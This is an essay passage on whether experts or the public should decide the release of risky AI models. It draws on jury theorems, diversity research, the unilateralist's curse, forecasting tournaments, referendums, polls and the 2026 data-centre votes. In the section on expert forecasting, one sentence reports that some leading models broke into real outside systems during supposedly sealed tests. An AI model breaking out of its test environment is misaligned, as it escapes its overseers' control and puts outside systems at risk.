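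Release and withholding are therefore not symmetrical. Both can lead to deaths, and people who decide on either should be able to defend their choice to those it leaves worse off. But a release exposes people to a new danger, so it requires a justification for overriding their right against it, while withholding mostly leaves them with the dangers they already faced. Still, for a woman with six months to live, a year's delay is as irreversible as any release. The company doesn't need her consent to wait, but she can reasonably ask it to look for a way to help her that doesn't endanger everyone else, such as letting her doctors use the model under supervision.

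## Whether experts or the public judge better

Suppose the dying woman's doctors ask a company for a model it has not released. Somebody has to estimate how likely the model is to help her and how likely an attacker is to get hold of it. These are questions of fact, and people who have studied the model should be better at answering them. Somebody also has to decide how much danger to strangers her treatment is worth. That is a question of value, and it isn't obvious that studying the model helps with it at all. (Even a group that judged both better would still have to answer Estlund's question about what makes it the boss.)

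In practice people easily mix up questions of fact and questions of value. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists never have complete proof, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it was both reporting test results and applying a standard of proof. A company that worried less about cyberattacks might have ruled out those capabilities on the same evidence. Experts can partly avoid this problem by reporting a probability and letting someone else decide whether it is low enough.

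### What a vote can find out

The best-known reason to trust a crowd on questions of fact is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains it for a group voting between two options, one of which is objectively correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty.

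Take a vote on whether Astra's safeguards will hold for a year. If an odd number *n* of people vote, and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Here *k* is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*.

| Voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
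|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, about 56 vote correctly on average. Chance typically moves that number by about five in either direction, so it falls below the 51 needed for a majority only about one time in six.

Large numbers can make up for a lack of expertise. If five experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, which is better than the 101 ordinary voters but worse than 1,001 of them. However, if each voter is right slightly less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a whole nation would almost always be wrong. Nobody knows whether the average person would be right more than half the time in a vote about Astra's safeguards. People who guessed would do little harm, since their guesses would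 tend to cancel out, but a popular misconception could push the average below half.

### When everyone reads the same report

Voters tend to make the same mistakes. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their judgements will still be correlated if they rely on the same evidence or learned to think about it in the same way.

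Suppose everyone judges a model by its developer's published report. For three models in four, the report is fair and each voter is right 60% of the time, but for the fourth it is misleading and that falls to 40%. The average voter is right 55% of the time, but a majority of 101 voters is right about 74% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their errors were independent. A hundred million voters would reach only 75%, because they would nearly always be wrong when the report was misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem in which larger groups do better, but the facts available to them limit their accuracy.

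Expert panels have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because their members often went to the same universities and use the same methods. If five experts trust the same faulty test, consulting all five is little better than consulting one. Irregular, the outside laboratory, was therefore more useful running its own tests of Astra than it would have been giving a second opinion on OpenAI's data.

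Some voters are also better judges than others. If their competence is known, the most accurate rule gives each voter a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. Somebody who is right 80% of the time should then have about seven times the weight of somebody who is right 55% of the time, and anyone who is usually wrong should have a negative weight. This is a mathematical argument for Brennan's epistocracy, but it requires a way to measure competence. The encyclopedia warns that a substitute such as a university degree may be misleading. Nobody has yet judged enough dangerous releases with known outcomes to have a reliable score.

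An accuracy score could also mislead, because Condorcet's theorem weights all mistakes equally. If one release in a thousand would cause a disaster, a voter who approves every release is right 99.9% of the time but would never stop a disaster. More general versions can weight mistakes differently, but somebody must then make a value judgment about how much worse it is to approve a disaster than to block a useful model.

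### Diversity against ability

Condorcet's voters only choose between answers that others supply. When a group has to find a solution, people who think differently may help one another in ways a vote doesn't capture. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of this that is easy to adapt to AI.

Suppose a model's safeguards have four possible versions, which score 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ann can improve a 25 to a 50 and a 75 to a 100, but she can't improve a 50. Ben can only improve a 50 to a 75. If each starts from a version picked at random, Ann finishes with 75 on average and Ben with about 69, so Ann is the better engineer. But if she starts at 25, she gets stuck at 50, and so would ten copies of her. Ann and Ben together can go from 25 to 50, then to 75, then to 100.

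The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a much broader claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated simple programs searching for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each program looked ahead by three fixed distances in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when it couldn't. There were 6,840 possible programs, and ten chosen at random did better together than the ten best. Hong and Page argued that this happened because the best programs tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places. They also offered a theorem, which Page summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

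Hélène Landemore, who later proposed the citizens' assembly on the pace of AI, built a case for democracy on this result. Landemore (2013) argues that, other things being equal, "more is smarter". She reasons that nobody knows what problems a country will face, or whose way of thinking it will need, and that the easiest way to get a wide variety of thinking is to include everyone. Where there isn't room for everyone, she would choose members by lot. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), which criticises her argument, notes her conclusion that a democratic procedure is likely to make better decisions than a council of experts.

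Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, thinks Hong and Page's theorem proves almost nothing. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she explains it with six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group containing all six. To pick the "best" group, someone rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best results, which will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver. Hong and Page assume that copies of a solver can do no more together than one can alone, and that all the different solvers together always find the answer. So the theorem shows only that the best solver working with all the others beats the best solver working alone. Thompson adds that ten people probably wouldn't all paint the same wall, as ten copies of a program might.

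Thompson also repeated the simulation and found that the most diverse groups, by Hong and Page's measure of diversity, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity explained why the random groups did well, the most diverse groups should have done best. She thinks the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

Some philosophers and political theorists have defended Hong and Page. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts her point about randomness as valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) replies that her test only shows the need for a better measure of diversity. Later tests of the model give the defenders little support. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) reports that the result depends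 on how random the values are, and *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from a replication that the models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. Romaniega proved that ability beats diversity in a version of the model where members can block one another's proposals. He uses the theorem to show how much the answer depends on the assumptions, and doesn't claim that it applies to society.

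*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that no choice between two options, such as whether to release a model, can satisfy Hong and Page's assumptions. Suppose withholding is the right answer, so "release" is the only wrong one. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes fails and that nobody moves away from the right answer after finding it, so everyone must get stuck at "release". But they also assume that for every wrong answer, somebody can find a better one, so somebody must be able to move from "release" to withholding.

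The theorem also doesn't cover disagreements about values, because it assumes that everyone agrees on how good each solution is. If Ben thought that stricter safeguards made a model worse, he and Ann could keep undoing each other's work.

A Linux maintainer may notice a danger that nobody at OpenAI would think of, even if she is worse at most other parts of safety testing. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, but less when they solve hard technical problems. Experts may therefore be best at finding a flaw in Astra's safeguards, while a more varied group might help them estimate how often criminals would exploit it.

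### When the most optimistic developer decides

Condorcet's voters make one decision together, whereas each AI company can release a model without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that this independence leads to too much action, even if everyone cares only about the common good.

In a hypothetical case, five developers could each publish the weights of much the same model, and publication would do more harm than good. They study the question separately, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes and causes the harm, however careful the others were.

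*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse, a similar problem in auctions. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the developer who releases a model when others hold back is probably the one who has most overestimated its benefits.

The developers could agree not to publish until several of them approve. The table shows what would happen if each developer also had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release to be harmful.

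| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | 99.999% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

If all five must approve, the most pessimistic developer decides, and about 41% of good releases never happen. Majority rule stops most harmful releases and allows most good ones. Compared with majority rule, unanimity stops fewer than one extra harmful release in every hundred and blocks 40 extra good ones in every hundred. If harmful and good releases are equally common, unanimity is the better rule only when a harmful release is at least 47 times as bad as the loss of a good one. That could easily be true of a model that might help someone make a plague, but not of one that sometimes gives bad tax advice. Experts can estimate the error rates, but how much worse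 one outcome is than the other is a value judgment.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people in this position from acting alone, and suggest three ways to follow it. The developers could share and discuss their evidence. They could defer to a rule or an institution, such as a majority vote among themselves or a regulator. Or each could correct her own judgement by remembering that her decision matters only if the other four hold back. If harmful and good releases are equally common, one favourable judgement against four unfavourable ones makes the release 729 times more likely to be harmful than good. But she would need to be sure that the others were holding back because of the danger and not because their models weren't ready.

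*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Many people whom later generations admired acted when most of their contemporaries would have stopped them. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but it is less persuasive when the danger is irreversible, because society could usually abandon a dissident's bad idea.

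Like Condorcet's theorem, the majority rule depends on independent errors. If all five developers rely on one test that wrongly clears a harmful model 10% of the time, they will all approve the model whenever the test makes this error, so the chance of a harmful release is 10% under every rule. The curse shows that one developer shouldn't act alone, but it doesn't show that the public should vote, because a committee of rivals or a public regulator might provide the check instead.

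### How well experts have predicted AI

The error rates in these examples are invented, and there is little evidence about the real ones. The best available comparison comes from a tournament that began in June 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

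An intelligent outsider who is good at forecasting can therefore do as well as a specialist. However, superforecasters are far from typical of the public, so this finding doesn't show that ordinary voters would do equally well. The superforecasters and the experts also both badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, but it reached that standard in July 2025.

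The two groups disagreed much more about the distant future. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, did little to narrow the gap. Their equal scores on the 38 questions don't show who is right about 2100, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

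Experts also disagree among themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, yet Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could end humanity and LeCun dismisses the idea. Experts' answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and another group how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control AI. The first group's median answer was 5% and the second's was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so these numbers are closer to expressions of worry than to measurements.

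The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions when their field is regular enough to learn and gives them prompt feedback. OpenAI's security staff get such feedback when they test whether Astra can break into a browser, because the attack either works or fails. They get much less when they estimate how criminals will behave a year after a release, and none when they estimate the chance of extinction. So their advantage over the public is probably largest on narrow technical questions. They can be wrong even on those. More than once in 2026, leading developers' models broke into real outside systems during tests the developers thought they had sealed off.

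ForecastBench also tests the public's forecasts, though on general world events rather than AI risk. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median public forecaster once ranked second, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as AI models improved. So the public trails the best forecasters on questions of fact. But if decisions should go to the best forecasters, many AI models would now rank above the average citizen.

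### Judging with money at stake

Many AI experts stand to gain or lose money from the decisions they advise on. Employees with shares in a company may become richer if a release goes well, while most of the people who bear the risk are outside the company. An employee who opposes a release may lose influence or their job.

This can distort people's judgement even if they are trying to be honest. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave volunteers the papers from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000, and offered them a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. When volunteers knew before reading which side they would represent, those on the motorcyclist's side predicted about $18,500 more than those on the driver's side. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. The volunteers seem to have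 read the evidence in their own side's favour. Employees of an AI company are in the same position as the volunteers who knew their side first, because they always know which side they are on before they see the test results.

A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results 27% more often when the manufacturer sponsored them. Drug companies publish under much stricter rules than AI companies do, so there is little reason to expect less bias in AI companies' research.

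This bias is especially harmful to the majority rule for the five developers. Suppose the hope of profit raises each developer's chance of wrongly judging a harmful release safe from 10% to 20%. If any one may act, the chance of a harmful release rises from 41% to 67%. If three must approve, it rises from 0.9% to 5.8%, more than six times as high. Adding a sixth or seventh company with the same financial motive wouldn't remove the bias. Including people who gain nothing from the release would help more.

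But a financial interest doesn't show that an expert is wrong. OpenAI gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it also had commercial reasons for caution, since a disaster would ruin its reputation and might bring lawsuits or a ban. Critics of AI have interests too. A nonprofit that warns of catastrophe may raise more money when people are frightened, and an academic who has predicted failure for years may be slow to recognise success. Members of the public who fear losing their jobs, or want a cheaper assistant, aren't neutral either, but their interests differ from one person to the next, so they are less likely to bias everyone's judgement in the same direction.

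### Nobody keeps score on values

People who agree on the chance that a technology will cause extinction can still disagree about whether to deploy it, and no forecasting tournament can show which of them is right. A good record of predicting elections or test scores is therefore no evidence of good judgement about how much risk to accept.

The theorems don't help much with questions of value either. Condorcet's theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have correct answers. Even if they do, there is no agreed way to check whether the average person, or the average AI researcher, gets them right more than half the time.

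People usually know more about their own lives than experts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the jury theorem in which each person votes on whether a policy is good for her rather than for everybody. If voters are right about this more often than not, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will tend to choose what is good for most people. An expert would have to judge this from the outside for millions of people with different jobs, illnesses and fears.

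A decision that benefits most people may still be a bad one. Suppose a release would lengthen 60 people's lives by ten days each and shorten 40 others' lives by ten years each. If everyone judges their own interests perfectly and votes accordingly, the release wins by 60 votes to 40, and the group loses nearly 400 years of life.

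## Whether a majority can be asked, in polls, elections and referendums

In that example, the release affects only the 100 voters, so it is obvious who should vote. A vote on Astra would be harder to organise because the electorate could be OpenAI's users, American citizens or everyone whose bank an attacker might break into, and a majority might support the release in one of these groups but not in another.

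### Who gets a vote

Many democratic theorists start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A vote among ChatGPT's users alone would violate this principle, because it would exclude people who face the risk without using the product.

Robert Nozick objected that the principle goes too far. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A defender can restrict the principle to interests that other people have no right to damage, such as safety. The principle would then still cover Astra's release, but probably not a chatbot's tone of voice.

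The political theorist Robert Goodin identified a harder problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide. A bank in Brazil would have to strengthen its defences if Astra were released but not otherwise, so the organisers couldn't finish the electoral roll until they knew the result. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. For a model that anyone with an internet connection can use, that means nearly everyone in the world.

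A vote can't settle who may vote, because somebody must first choose the voters for that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people." Real electorates come from wars, treaties and old statutes, and most people accept them because they have no better alternative.

A narrower rule would give a vote to everyone whom a decision legally binds. Americans could then decide whether OpenAI may release a model, since American law binds OpenAI. But the release itself doesn't legally bind anyone, so a hospital in Vietnam would have no claim to a vote, however much danger it faces.

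A national vote therefore carries more weight against a release than for one. If American voters forbid a release, they protect foreigners as well as themselves, and foreigners mostly lose a product that nobody had promised them. If they approve it, they accept the risk for themselves but also impose it on the other 96% of humanity, who had no vote.

The answer can also depend on which public is asked. An October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The two polls asked different questions, and good feelings about AI aren't consent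 to a dangerous model. Still, a company looking for a favourable majority would have good reason to ask adults worldwide rather than only Americans.

### A power station and a mosquito

In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. Construction had begun in 1972, and opposition had grown during the work. On June 28, 1978, parliament passed a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy that would let the plant operate, but the law would take effect only if voters approved it in a referendum.

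About 64% of registered voters took part on November 5, and 50.5% of them voted no. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the plant never opened.

Austrians accepted this very close result, even though each side had won only about 32% of the electorate, well short of majority consent. Some voters were also judging Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they liked nuclear power. He stayed in office and won the next election comfortably.

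The result also depended on who could vote. In Vorarlberg, the province furthest from the plant, about 84% voted no, and without Vorarlberg's votes the yes side would have won. Czechoslovaks and Hungarians living downstream could not vote.

The Florida Keys held a smaller vote in 2016. The local mosquito-control district wanted to test mosquitoes that the British company Oxitec had genetically modified so that their offspring would die young. It aimed to suppress a species that spreads dengue and Zika. The district planned the trial for Key Haven, a suburb near Key West, and many residents objected.

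On November 8, voters across the county voted on whether to hold a trial, and Key Haven held its own vote. Turnout was high because the presidential election was the same day, and about three quarters of Florida's registered voters took part. Around 58% of the county's voters supported a trial, while around 65% of Key Haven's opposed it. Both votes were advisory. The district's board approved a trial but decided to look for another site.

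This was a fair compromise, and it worked because the board could move the trial. The mosquitoes rarely fly more than a few hundred metres, so the board could give the county its trial without affecting Key Haven. OpenAI could not exempt a single suburb in the same way if it released Astra's weights.

The trial that people voted for never took place. Oxitec replaced the mosquito with a newer strain, which a federal agency approved in 2020. The first releases came in 2021 on other islands in the Keys, without another vote. The new strain was arguably close enough to the old one, but AI models change much faster than mosquitoes. If voters had approved GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI would have had to decide by November whether their approval also covered GPT-6.2 Astra.

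### What pollsters have found

A pollster can question a sample of a country in a few days. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed Americans in the autumn of 2025. It published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) three days before launching its Statement on Superintelligence, so it had an interest in what the survey found.

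A year later, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the results just before the midterm elections. The firm sells communications advice, so it isn't quite neutral either.

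*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the news agency Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, neither of which has a campaign to promote. The news outlet Politico hired the London polling firm Public First to survey six countries, and *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) reports the American results.

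| Poll | Americans questioned | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Developing superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
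| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | Adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

All four polls found more support for caution than for speed, and results were broadly similar whether or not a poll had a campaigning or commercial sponsor. Objections to the present pace are therefore unlikely to be limited to activists among Americans.

In the Public First poll, though, the 48% who want a pause are not a majority. Pollsters usually estimate the error due to chance as 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people questioned. For 2,064 people and a share near one half, this is about 2.2 percentage points, so the true share is probably a little below half. Excluding the 22% who don't know, about 61% want a pause, so whether a majority wants one again depends on how the undecided are counted.

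Answers were similar in the other five countries. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that in each of the six, between 45.1% and 50.8% of people wanted a pause and between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted to continue. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. In several countries, most people also said they could accept falling behind other nations if that made AI safer. But all six are rich Western countries, with about a tenth of the world's people between them.

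### How the question changes the answer

Two polls from the same week in September give different impressions of public support for pausing AI. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing, because AI is already good enough, and continuing for the sake of large benefits, about half chose the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, most of whom wanted AI to slow down and very few of whom wanted to stop it completely. Both results can be true, because people who wanted slower progress could not choose that in the first poll and may have settled for a pause.

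The share of people who report fear of AI also depends on the answer scale. In the Public First poll, 63% of Americans thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, 33% thought there was a high risk of human extinction. Only 37% of Public First's sample chose one of the two answers above "moderate", so the two groups may have had much the same opinions, even though a campaigner can quote 63% and a company 33%.

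People also answer differently about themselves than about society. In The Pulse of NH's report, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally and 49% bad. A majority might therefore vote to keep using AI and also vote that the country would be better off without it.

Some poll answers group together people who want different things. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both those who would develop superhuman AI once it is proven safe and those who never would. For "expert-level" AI, a less powerful kind, the institute reports the two groups separately, with 40% who would wait for proof of safety and control and 17% who would never build it. Most of these opponents have therefore set a condition for changing their minds, but they haven't said what would count as proof, which OpenAI and its critics disagree about.

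Some changes in a poll's wording don't affect the answers. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) asked 2,000 American adults whether AI, robots, or both needed careful management, choosing the term at random for each person. About 82% agreed, and the choice of term made no measurable difference. Telling people about AI's threat to humanity also did not change their views on military investment in AI. Wording probably matters more when it changes the options people choose between than when it replaces one noun with another.

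Consent could quickly go out of date. In 2018, the same survey found that 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Opinion was split on machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human, with 31% in favour and 27% against. Eight years later, 58% of voters opposed building superintelligence. The questions aren't identical, but a company that had won narrow approval in 2018 could hardly rely on it now.

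Majorities are much harder to find on who should decide. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters. Eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China, but they were divided on who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The Future of Life Institute found the most support for international scientific organisations, with national government agencies close behind. Americans who want caution may well disagree about whether experts or politicians should enforce it.

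### Forty-one local votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written after officials had counted all 41.

People still quote an earlier count, 33 of about 45, which makes it look as though a quarter of the measures failed. That count dates from the morning after the vote, when Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 33 had passed, six more were on course to pass and five places had published no results. Totals also differ because trackers disagree about which measures to include. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* attributes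 the figure of 41 to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, and the broadcaster CNBC.

*The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts 265,967 votes on the local measures, with 77% for restriction. It was written for an outlet that campaigns against the industry, and its total predates the final count, but the share is in line with individual results. But those voters are only about one American adult in a thousand, and they don't represent the rest. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. More than half of the 41 began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so the votes tended to take place where people were already angry.

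The measures also differed a good deal. Some towns banned data centres outright, while others adopted a 180-day moratorium or required voter approval for large projects. The most common measure, especially in the Midwest, capped the electricity a centre could use, typically at 25 megawatts. That limit would allow an ordinary data centre but exclude the huge ones AI companies want.

Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, was the only place that voted in the industry's favour. A company was already building a large AI data centre there, having started about three weeks after residents learned of the plan. Michael Swartz, a resident, collected signatures for a measure to require independent reviews and public hearings for big projects in future. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*.

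Even this vote is hard to read as approval of AI. The mayor, who opposed the measure, said the vote was not a referendum on data centres and that the measure would have been expensive for a small town. Swartz blamed the town's description of his proposal on the ballot paper. He told The Straits Times that "even I would've voted no" given that language (*Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*).

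### Power bills or a pause

David Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that the votes show voters want a pause on AI development itself. He calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" and thinks the new Congress has a duty to produce one. Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

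Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, disagrees. He thinks voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. On his account, a town that refuses a large server campus has decided what to build and who should pay for it, not whether anyone should train a more powerful model.

The best direct evidence supports Landes, though it comes from a national survey taken before the election. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports that 65% of the 1,000 American adults they surveyed in August opposed data centres in their communities. When people explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

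Some evidence also supports Krueger. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), exit polls showed that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expect AI to help society were more open to one. This suggests that attitudes to AI and to data centres are linked, but it doesn't show which comes first. A voter might dislike AI because of his electricity bill, or he might dislike it for other reasons and mention the bill because it is easier to explain to a pollster.

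The measures are poor evidence of support for a pause because they mostly move data centres elsewhere. Harwood's mayor said he had hurried to approve his town's project so that neighbouring Fargo wouldn't get it. Krueger himself says a moratorium on data centres isn't enough. He wants manufacturers to stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models, a proposal no town voted on.

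His case is better where he relies on polls about AI, which show more support for a pause than for carrying on. But about half the public chose a pause when given two options, a much smaller share than the 77% who voted to restrict data centres. The YouGov survey also suggests that many who would accept a pause would dislike an indefinite one.

### One vote for a whole programme

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections, and several of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on building them and became governor-elect of Texas, where Republicans had held the office for decades. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Engadget describes the question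 as covering both AI and data centres. If so, the results don't show how many voters had only one of them in mind.

The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy worried voters more. Each voter had one vote for Congress to express a view on all of these, so the result can badly misrepresent what voters think about any one issue.

A party can win an election even when most voters disagree with it on every issue. In an imaginary election, the Red party wants a public body to approve every frontier model, and the Blue party doesn't. They also disagree about taxes and hospitals. Of 100 voters, 40 agree with Red on all three issues. Another 20 agree with Red only on AI, 20 only on taxes and 20 only on hospitals. If everyone votes for the party they agree with more often, Blue wins by 60 to 40, yet 60 voters agree with Red on each issue, including AI.

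This is Ostrogorski's paradox. It can occur even when nobody lies, votes tactically or misunderstands the parties' promises. In the real midterms, the result could have misrepresented opinion on AI in either direction. Some people who wanted a pause on AI surely voted Republican because of taxes, and some who were enthusiastic about AI voted Democrat because of petrol prices.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

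The winners could write their position into law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun to review models.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that after the pause, companies would need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems. Officials, rather than OpenAI or the public, would then decide whether to allow a model like Astra. A board of AI experts would advise them, so the bill would create something close to the delegation that Tucker and Pettit describe. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could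 lose the right to exist.

The 58% in the Bryson Gillette poll do not necessarily support the bill, because the poll concerned AI smarter than humans at nearly everything and the bill covers more than that. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Someone could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, and a voter who opposes AI smarter than humans at nearly everything might not want to ban those models.

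According to Landes, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 passed that level in 2023.

Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the midterms, and any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in January must be reintroduced in the new one. Its supporters would then need a majority in the House and, in practice, usually 60 of the 100 senators. President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. These rules can stop a policy that most Americans want, but they also protect people from a majority that knows little about the policy it supports.

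### What each vote can authorise

A poll can't authorise anything, because respondents give their opinions without being told that they will count as a decision, and people outside the sample don't take part at all. At most, a poll is evidence of what the public would agree to, which is hypothetical consent. Polls are still useful for rebutting false claims. For example, after AP-NORC found 64% saying AI was moving "too fast", a company can't plausibly treat the public's silence as acceptance of the pace.

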